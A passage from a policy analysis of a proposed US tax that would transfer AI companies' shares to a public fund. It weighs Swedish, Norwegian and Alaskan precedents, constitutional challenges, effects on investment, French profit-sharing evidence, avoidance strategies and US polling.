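Trustees who are willing to act also need to be able to make their decisions last. Research on companies owned by charitable foundations, which are common in parts of Europe, suggests that these companies keep to their mission better when the foundation's directors are separate from the managers but still think of themselves as owners. *Amoral Drift* doubts that Anthropic's trustees will come to feel that way in one-year terms. OpenAI's directors were separate enough in 2023, but they knew so little about the mood of the staff that, according to WilmerHale, they did not expect firing Sam Altman to destabilise the company. A fund's trustees could avoid that mistake by meeting employees regularly and finding out who would stay before dismissing anyone.

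## Whether a fund would survive courts, investors and elections

Sweden is the only country that has set up collective ownership funds under worker control, and it kept them for eight years. An American fund that needed four years or more to build its stake would have to survive at least one presidential election and probably several lawsuits.

### How Sweden's funds worked in practice

The Swedish law of 1983 created five regional funds. Westerberg (2022), in *From Marxist Venture to Venture Capitalists*, used the funds' archives to reconstruct what they did. The funds' money came from a 20% tax on company profits above 500,000 kronor and an extra charge on employers of 0.2% of payroll. Each fund could receive 400 million kronor a year until 1990. nordics.info's *Wage earner funds in Sweden, 1960s & 70s* puts the combined limit at 17.5 billion kronor.

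The law also limited the funds' power within each company. No fund could hold more than 8% of the votes in a listed company, and the local union could ask to cast half of a fund's votes. Together, the five funds could have bought nearly 40% of a company, but they never combined their votes to take control of one.

Each year the funds had to pay the public pension system a return of 3% after inflation. Pontusson and Kuruvilla (1992), in *Swedish wage-earner funds*, found that they generally met their financial objectives, and at the end of 1989 they were 7.7 billion kronor ahead of the target. Share prices then fell sharply, and by the end of 1991 the funds were 2.3 billion kronor behind. A fund that had exactly matched the stock market would also have missed the target. Sweden's audit office calculated that the funds had done about 5% worse than a comparable share index, which is a respectable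 result given that seven of the nine members on each board were union representatives with no experience of managing investments.

By the end of 1991 the funds were worth about 20 billion kronor. Three-quarters of the money was in listed companies, mostly large ones. The funds owned 2.6% of the Stockholm stock exchange, which made them its eighth-largest owner, but they had little say. In 1990 one fund wanted to nominate an outside candidate to the board of the clothing company H&M, in which it was a big investor. The majority owner, Stefan Persson, refused. The fund's chief executive thought it would have been "politically impossible" to put forward one of the fund's own people. Another fund tried to buy shares in the steelmaker Avesta when it listed in 1987, but according to one of the fund's board members, Avesta's owner made sure the fund got none.

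The funds also put about 4% of their money into small unlisted companies, where the 8% limit did not apply and four of the five funds took board seats. These investments went badly, and the government's liquidators later found that only five of the 52 companies had real prospects of growth. Other investors had offered the funds few of the best deals, and a private finance company abandoned a joint venture with one fund after a small-business lobby attacked it. One fund's first managing director received anonymous hate mail. A fund for AI companies could face a similar boycott, and it would need experienced board candidates.

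Pontusson and Kuruvilla concluded that the funds gave workers only limited influence over company decisions. Whyman (2004), in *An Analysis of Wage-Earner Funds in Sweden*, assessed the funds' finances more favorably but also found that the influence employees gained was inconsistent and of little significance.

### Abolition and what happened to the money

A centre-right coalition under Carl Bildt won the 1991 election, and its first bill was to abolish the funds. The government moved their shares into a liquidation fund and told the managers to sell everything by July 1994, shortly before the next election. The audit office estimated that the hurried restructuring cost 3 billion kronor.

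The government distributed the proceeds so that a later Social Democratic government could not restore the funds. About 6.5 billion kronor went to two new investment companies, Atle and Bure, whose shares went partly to the businesses that had paid the most profits tax. Roughly 20 billion kronor went to research foundations and universities. Share prices had recovered, so the total was more than the funds had held in 1991. According to Westerberg, Bure later became a large investor in private hospitals and schools, so money that a union federation had wanted for economic democracy helped privatise the welfare state.

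The Social Democrats returned to power in 1994 but did not revive the wage-earner funds. They turned the remaining 370 million kronor into a public pension fund for investing in small companies.

### Why the Swedish funds fell

Most Swedes came to oppose the funds, but few cared enough to change their vote. Between September 1981 and August 1982, opposition rose from 38% to 57% and support fell from 27% to 15%. The Social Democrats still won the elections of 1982, 1985 and 1988 while supporting or running the funds. Voters ranked the funds only sixth among the issues of the 1982 election and sixteenth in 1985.

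Employers cared far more, and their confederation began its campaign in 1978. On October 4, 1983, between 75,000 and 100,000 people marched against the funds in one of the largest demonstrations in Swedish history. The organisers repeated the protest every year until the funds were abolished, though with less success. *Swedish business as a social movement?* (Westerberg, 2025) describes how such rallies became a unifying cause for business. *What is it actually about?* (Warner) calls the pattern "asymmetric mobilisation" and traces how the Social Democrats' decisions contributed to the defeat.

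Those decisions had weakened the plan before the largest march took place. Kjell-Olof Feldt, who became finance minister in 1982, thought Meidner's version was unrealistic and lost votes. In 1981 his group replaced the handover of new shares with purchases on the stock market. *Wage-Earner Funds in Sweden* (del Rosal, 2025) blames part of the party as well as the owners of capital. Party activists who preferred the original plan had no organisation of their own to fight for it.

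The order of events suggests that the concession did the plan more harm than good. Opposition grew most after the party had given up the most radical part of the plan, so the weaker version did not win over its critics. It also left the funds with few defenders, because a machinist whose union could cast 3% of the votes at the annual meeting had little to lose when they closed. In the employers' own polling, the share of entrepreneurs who considered the funds the biggest threat to them fell from 72% in 1983 to 14% by 1988. The Bildt government thus abolished the funds after the anger had largely passed. It did so on principle and lost almost no political support.

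The same could happen to an American fund, since its opponents would need to win only one election to end it.

### Why Norway's and Alaska's funds have lasted

Norway created its wealth fund by law in 1990, and governments of the left and the right have kept it. Alaska's fund is older. Both get their money from oil under public land or the public seabed, so no company had to dilute its shareholders' stakes to fill them.

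Norway's fund invests only abroad, so it never votes against the chairman of a Norwegian company. The foreign companies whose managers it opposes have no votes in Norwegian elections.

Yearly cheques to residents protect Alaska's fund in a different way. In a 1999 advisory vote, 83% of voters rejected a plan to spend some of the fund's earnings on government services. The cheques are less secure than the fund's principal, which politicians can't spend unless Alaskans approve a constitutional amendment. In 2016 the governor cut the cheque by about half to reduce a budget deficit, and the state's supreme court ruled the next year that he could.

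The most useful comparison is with Sweden's Fourth Fund, a public pension fund that began buying shares in Swedish companies in 1974 and still exists. Bildt's government left it alone. Like the wage-earner funds, it was a public body that owned Swedish shares, so dislike of public shareholding cannot by itself explain why those funds were abolished. The Fourth Fund's money came from pension contributions, and nobody had presented it as a first step towards taking over Swedish industry.

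| Fund | Source of money | Where it invested | Who would lose if it closed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden's wage-earner funds | Profits tax and payroll charge | Swedish companies | Nobody directly | Abolished after eight years |
| Sweden's Fourth Fund | Pension contributions | Swedish companies at first | Future pensioners | Running since 1974 |
| Norway's wealth fund | Oil and gas revenue | Abroad | The state budget | Running since 1990 |
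| Alaska's fund | Oil royalties | Worldwide | Nearly every resident | Running since 1976 |

The funds that lasted either spread their money widely or avoided trying to control domestic companies. A fund with a large voting stake in OpenAI, held to influence the company, would do neither and would make powerful opponents.

Sanders's bill would have fewer opponents than Sweden's funds did, because it would tax only a small number of very large companies. The Swedish profits tax reached thousands of small businesses, whose owners protested in large numbers in Stockholm. The companies taxed under Sanders's bill could spend heavily on advertising and lobbying, and they could point out that many retirement accounts hold their shares, but they could not easily organize a similar protest by small-business owners.

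Yearly payments like Alaska's would give the public a reason to defend the fund, but also a reason to resist costly safety measures. A compromise would be to make modest payments from a separate, more diversified fund, so that the trustees who vote the AI shares do not have to raise the money for them.

### Whether a compulsory share issue is a taking

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. If a court ruled that Sanders's tax was such a taking, the government would have to pay for the shares. That would cost $7 trillion by his office's estimate, more than the federal government collects in a year, so the ruling would effectively end the plan.

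Bearer-Friend and Polcz expect this challenge. Supporters can answer that every tax takes property, and the Supreme Court has repeatedly said that taxes are not takings. Nobody is compensated for paying income tax. Supporters can also argue that if Congress may tax a company in cash, it may accept payment in another form. Bearer-Friend and Polcz note that governments at every level already accept property in payment of tax debts. Some Massachusetts towns let people over 60 work off part of their property tax as volunteers. The face-recognition company Clearview AI settled a private class action by giving the people it had harmed a 23% stake in the company.

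But the Massachusetts pensioner can pay cash instead, and Clearview agreed to its settlement, while a developer under Sanders's bill would have no such choice.

The most threatening precedent for the bill is *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015). Under a farm programme from the 1930s, the federal government could require raisin growers to hand over part of their crop, 47% in one season, to keep prices high. The Supreme Court ruled that this was a taking, even though the growers kept a claim on some of the proceeds. The Court distinguished the case from an oyster-shell tax it had upheld in 1929. The raisins were the growers' own property, while oysters in Maryland's waters belonged to the state, so the packers were paying for something the public owned, and they could pay in cash.

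A developer would argue that its shares are like the raisins. Supporters would reply that the models are more like the oysters, because companies built them from material that the public created. That comparison is legally weak, because Maryland owned its oysters and no statute gives the public ownership of the internet's text. A better reply is that the raisin programme was a market regulation, not a tax, and *Horne* did not overturn the rule that taxes are not takings.

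A legal challenge would also depend on whose property the government was taking. The company would create new shares, so investors would lose only through dilution. During the 2008 financial crisis, the government received almost 80% of the insurer AIG in return for a rescue loan, and a large shareholder, Starr International, sued over the dilution. A federal appeals court ruled in 2017 that the claim belonged to AIG, which had chosen not to sue.

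If courts applied that rule to an AI developer, its board would have to bring the case. Under Sanders's bill, the fund could soon elect much or all of that board, and the directors it elected would be unlikely to vote to sue it. A board that wanted to sue would therefore do better to file before the fund first votes for directors. If the board later refused to sue, a judge might let other shareholders sue on the company's behalf.

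### Whether it is a direct tax

Another part of the Constitution requires Congress to divide any "direct" tax among the states by population, which would make a share tax unworkable. California has about 12% of the US population, so companies there could bear only that portion of the total, although several leading developers are based in San Francisco. West Virginia would owe its portion even if it had no AI company to tax.

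Taxes on land are direct. The Sixteenth Amendment, ratified in 1913, exempts income taxes from the rule. A tax on half of a company's shares is not a tax on income, since a developer would owe it even in a year of heavy losses. Its supporters would therefore have to show that it is an excise, which is a tax on an activity. An excise only has to apply at the same rate nationwide.

Defenders of Sanders's tax have a fairly good precedent. In 1911 the Supreme Court upheld a tax on corporate profits as an excise on doing business as a corporation. From 1916 to 1926 Congress also charged companies an excise based on the value of their capital stock. Sanders's tax applies to companies because they sell AI products, and it uses their shares to measure what they owe. Opponents would answer that the capital stock tax took at most $1 in cash for every $1,000 of value. A court might decide that a levy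 of half the company was a tax on owning it, even if Congress called it an excise.

*Moore v. United States* (2024) shows how unsettled the law is. Charles and Kathleen Moore owned about 13% of an Indian farm tool company that had never paid them a dividend. A 2017 law imposed a one-time tax on American shareholders for the past profits of such companies, and the Moores owed about $15,000. They argued that they had received no income, so the tax was a direct tax on their property. The Court upheld the tax 7–2, reasoning that the company had earned income and Congress could treat its shareholders as having earned it.

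The majority in *Moore* said it was not deciding whether Congress could tax people's holdings, their wealth or a rise in the value of their property. Four of the nine justices, in separate opinions, indicated that income must be realised (actually received) before Congress can tax it without apportionment, which means dividing the tax among the states. *Moore* therefore supports the case for one-time taxes in general but gives little support to a tax on a company that has earned no profit. Bearer-Friend and Polcz fairly describe the scope of the apportionment rule as far from certain.

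Congress could improve the odds by defining the tax as a sum of money owed for the privilege of running a large AI business and letting companies choose to pay in shares. This would answer the raisin growers' argument, because no company would have to hand over shares. But the government would have to value each company, and a cash bill for half that value would look even more like a tax on property. A lower rate would be easier to defend on both grounds. A fund that buys shares on the market with money from a levy, as Sweden's did, avoids the problem altogether because companies or employers pay an ordinary cash tax.

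The litigation could take years. Congress passed the tax challenged in *Moore* in December 2017, and the Court ruled in June 2024. People who object to a federal tax must normally pay it first and then sue for a refund, so a fund might be able to vote its shares while the case went on, but it might have to give them back if the challenge succeeded. Directors who expected that outcome would have little reason to fear the fund.

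The ban on takings could protect a fund once it existed. Sweden's funds were government agencies, so parliament could dissolve them without compensating anyone, and Congress could do the same to a federally owned fund. Congress would find it much harder to seize shares that belonged to a private trust with workers or citizens as its legal beneficiaries, because they could claim compensation. But the law would first have to give them a property right. The Supreme Court decided in 1960 that people have no such right to their future Social Security benefits, even after paying into the system for decades.

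### What a share tax would do to investment

A one-time tax that nobody expects cannot discourage investment that has already happened, and the owners of existing data centres can do nothing to avoid the loss. A yearly levy can discourage new investment because investors can see it coming. Suppose investors want a return of 10% a year and a developer is considering a project that would earn 11%. After a surprise one-time tax, the project is still worth funding, since new investors will keep everything they earn. With a levy of 2% of the company every year, the project must earn about 12% to satisfy them, and the developer will drop it.

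The one-time tax has this advantage only if investors believe the government will not repeat it. A government that has already taken half of the AI industry may find it hard to persuade them. Investors who saw a one-in-ten chance of another 50% tax would pay about 5% less for the shares.

Sanders's tax would also recur in practice, because each start-up would owe it on passing $200 million in yearly receipts. If investors think a new company has a one-in-ten chance of being worth $10 billion and will otherwise fail, the company is worth about $1 billion to them without the tax. If they expect the tax to take half of the company should it succeed, that value falls to $500 million. The lower value could leave existing developers with fewer challengers.

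The bill's rule on matching shares would add to the problem. If a company sold shares to pay for a $40 billion data centre, the project would have to add at least $80 billion to the company's value for the existing private owners to break even. The rule would not apply if the company borrowed the money or used its profits, so developers would probably borrow far more. That could be bad for safety, because a company with large debts would find it harder to postpone a product.

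Bearer-Friend and Polcz admit that any prediction about investment is speculative. They also cite an argument that tax rules have already subsidised AI heavily, in which case a new tax would partly correct a distortion.

### Evidence from France

The best evidence on compulsory sharing comes from France, which has made larger companies share profits with their employees since 1967. Employees receive cash or savings but no control over the company. The company owes them half of its "excess" profit multiplied by the share of wages in its value added. Excess profit is after-tax profit above 5% of the company's equity. A company with €10 million in after-tax profit and €40 million in equity has an excess profit of €8 million. If wages make up 60% of its value added, it owes its employees €2.4 million.

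At first the scheme covered only companies with more than 100 employees, but in 1990 the government lowered the threshold to 50. *The Effects of Mandatory Profit-Sharing on Workers and Firms* (2023), by the economists Elio Nimier-David, David Sraer and David Thesmar, compares newly covered companies with companies whose obligations stayed the same, before and after the change.

Workers' share of company income rose by 1.8 percentage points and the share going to profits fell by 1.4 points. The economists found no effect on investment or productivity. Lower-skilled workers gained the most, while the total pay of highly skilled workers did not change. On average, companies with excess profits paid out 10.5% of their pre-tax income.

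These results are encouraging for a levy on high profits like Meidner's, but they are less informative about a levy on the company itself. The French formula exempts the first 5% of return, so owners pay nothing extra on a project that barely breaks even. A yearly levy of 2% of a company's shares would fall on good and bad projects alike. Westerberg also notes that France originally compensated companies in full through the tax system. The companies in the study had between 50 and 100 employees, and few of them could have moved abroad or needed billions from new investors.

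The study did find one clear sign of avoidance. Before 1990, unusually many companies had just under 100 employees, and the cluster disappeared when the threshold moved. Companies had apparently stayed small to avoid sharing about a tenth of their profits. A developer close to Sanders's threshold of $200 million in sales would have far more at stake. If it were worth $4 billion, crossing the threshold would cost its owners $2 billion.

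### Leaving the country or changing shape

A company could not avoid the tax by moving its legal home from Delaware to Texas, because the tax would be federal. Avoiding it by moving abroad would also be difficult. Under a 2004 law, the United States generally taxes an American company's new foreign parent as an American company if the original company's shareholders own at least 80% of the parent.

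A company founded abroad would be harder to reach. Congress could not easily force a British company to issue shares, since British law governs how it does so. But Congress could threaten to shut the company out of the American market, as it did when it ordered the Chinese owner of TikTok to sell the app or face a ban. The Supreme Court upheld that law in January 2025. The threat works because few AI companies could do without American customers. A smaller country that made the same threat might lose the company.

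Sweden's experience of how investors react to such funds is mixed. The packaging company Tetra Pak moved its headquarters to Switzerland in 1981, while politicians were still arguing over the funds, but Sweden's high personal taxes gave its owners another reason to go. Swedish share prices rose strongly in most of the years the funds were buying.

A developer cannot move an existing data centre but could build the next one in another country. Researchers can leave more easily. A group of them could resign and found a company too small to owe the tax, but they would need a lot of money for chips, and their investors would know that the company would owe the tax if it succeeded.

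Companies seem more likely to restructure than to leave. A developer could pay staff with contracts that track the share price, as Huawei's virtual shares do, to avoid issuing shares that the fund would have to match. It could also raise money by promising investors part of its revenue. The fund would still own half of the shares, but a growing part of the company's income would go to people who held none. To prevent this, lawmakers would have to apply the tax to any contract that works like a share, and companies' lawyers would then look for contracts that the law's definition didn't cover.

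Companies would have fewer places to move if many countries adopted a tax together. The economists Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman have proposed that the G20 group of large economies charge big companies 0.2% of the value of their stock each year, which companies could pay in new shares. At that rate, a fund would own about 2% of a company after ten years. The proposal could raise a lot of money without driving companies away, but it would give the fund very little influence.

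### What Americans told pollsters

Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) is the most direct test of opinion. It questioned 1,690 US adults on June 18 and 19. Half of them read that "a Senator" had proposed a law to make AI companies "transfer 50% of their stock" to a fund "owned by the American public". Of these 849 people, 69% supported the proposal, 21% strongly and 48% somewhat. The other 841 read the same question but naming Bernie Sanders, and 64% were in favour. With groups of this size, the five-point gap could be due to chance.

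Sanders's name made a larger difference among Republicans. Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) reports that 59% of them supported the proposal when the question referred to an unnamed senator, compared with 48% when it named Sanders. Among Democrats, 82% supported the version that didn't name him.

These figures are remarkable for a plan to take half of an industry, but the support may be soft. The published results show no option for people who were unsure, and the question did not mention lower share prices, retirement savings or who would run the fund. Regulation was more popular than ownership in the same survey, with 81% wanting the government to be able to block risky AI systems and 89% wanting independent reviews before release.

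Questions about public funds in general get less support. In February 2025, the Napolitan News Service's *Survey of 1,000 Registered Voters* (2025) found 36% in favour of an investment fund "owned by the federal government", 37% against and 27% unsure. Only 10% could correctly say what a sovereign wealth fund was. The difference from Verasight's result probably comes partly from the "not sure" option and partly from describing the fund as owned by the government rather than by "the American public". Opponents of Sanders's bill would certainly describe its fund as government-owned.

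Support rises again when companies receive public money. In an August 2025 poll of 600 people, 62% thought the government "should have a stake" in companies that matter for national security and receive taxpayers' money (The Washington Times, 2025). None of these questions covered whether the government should vote its shares.
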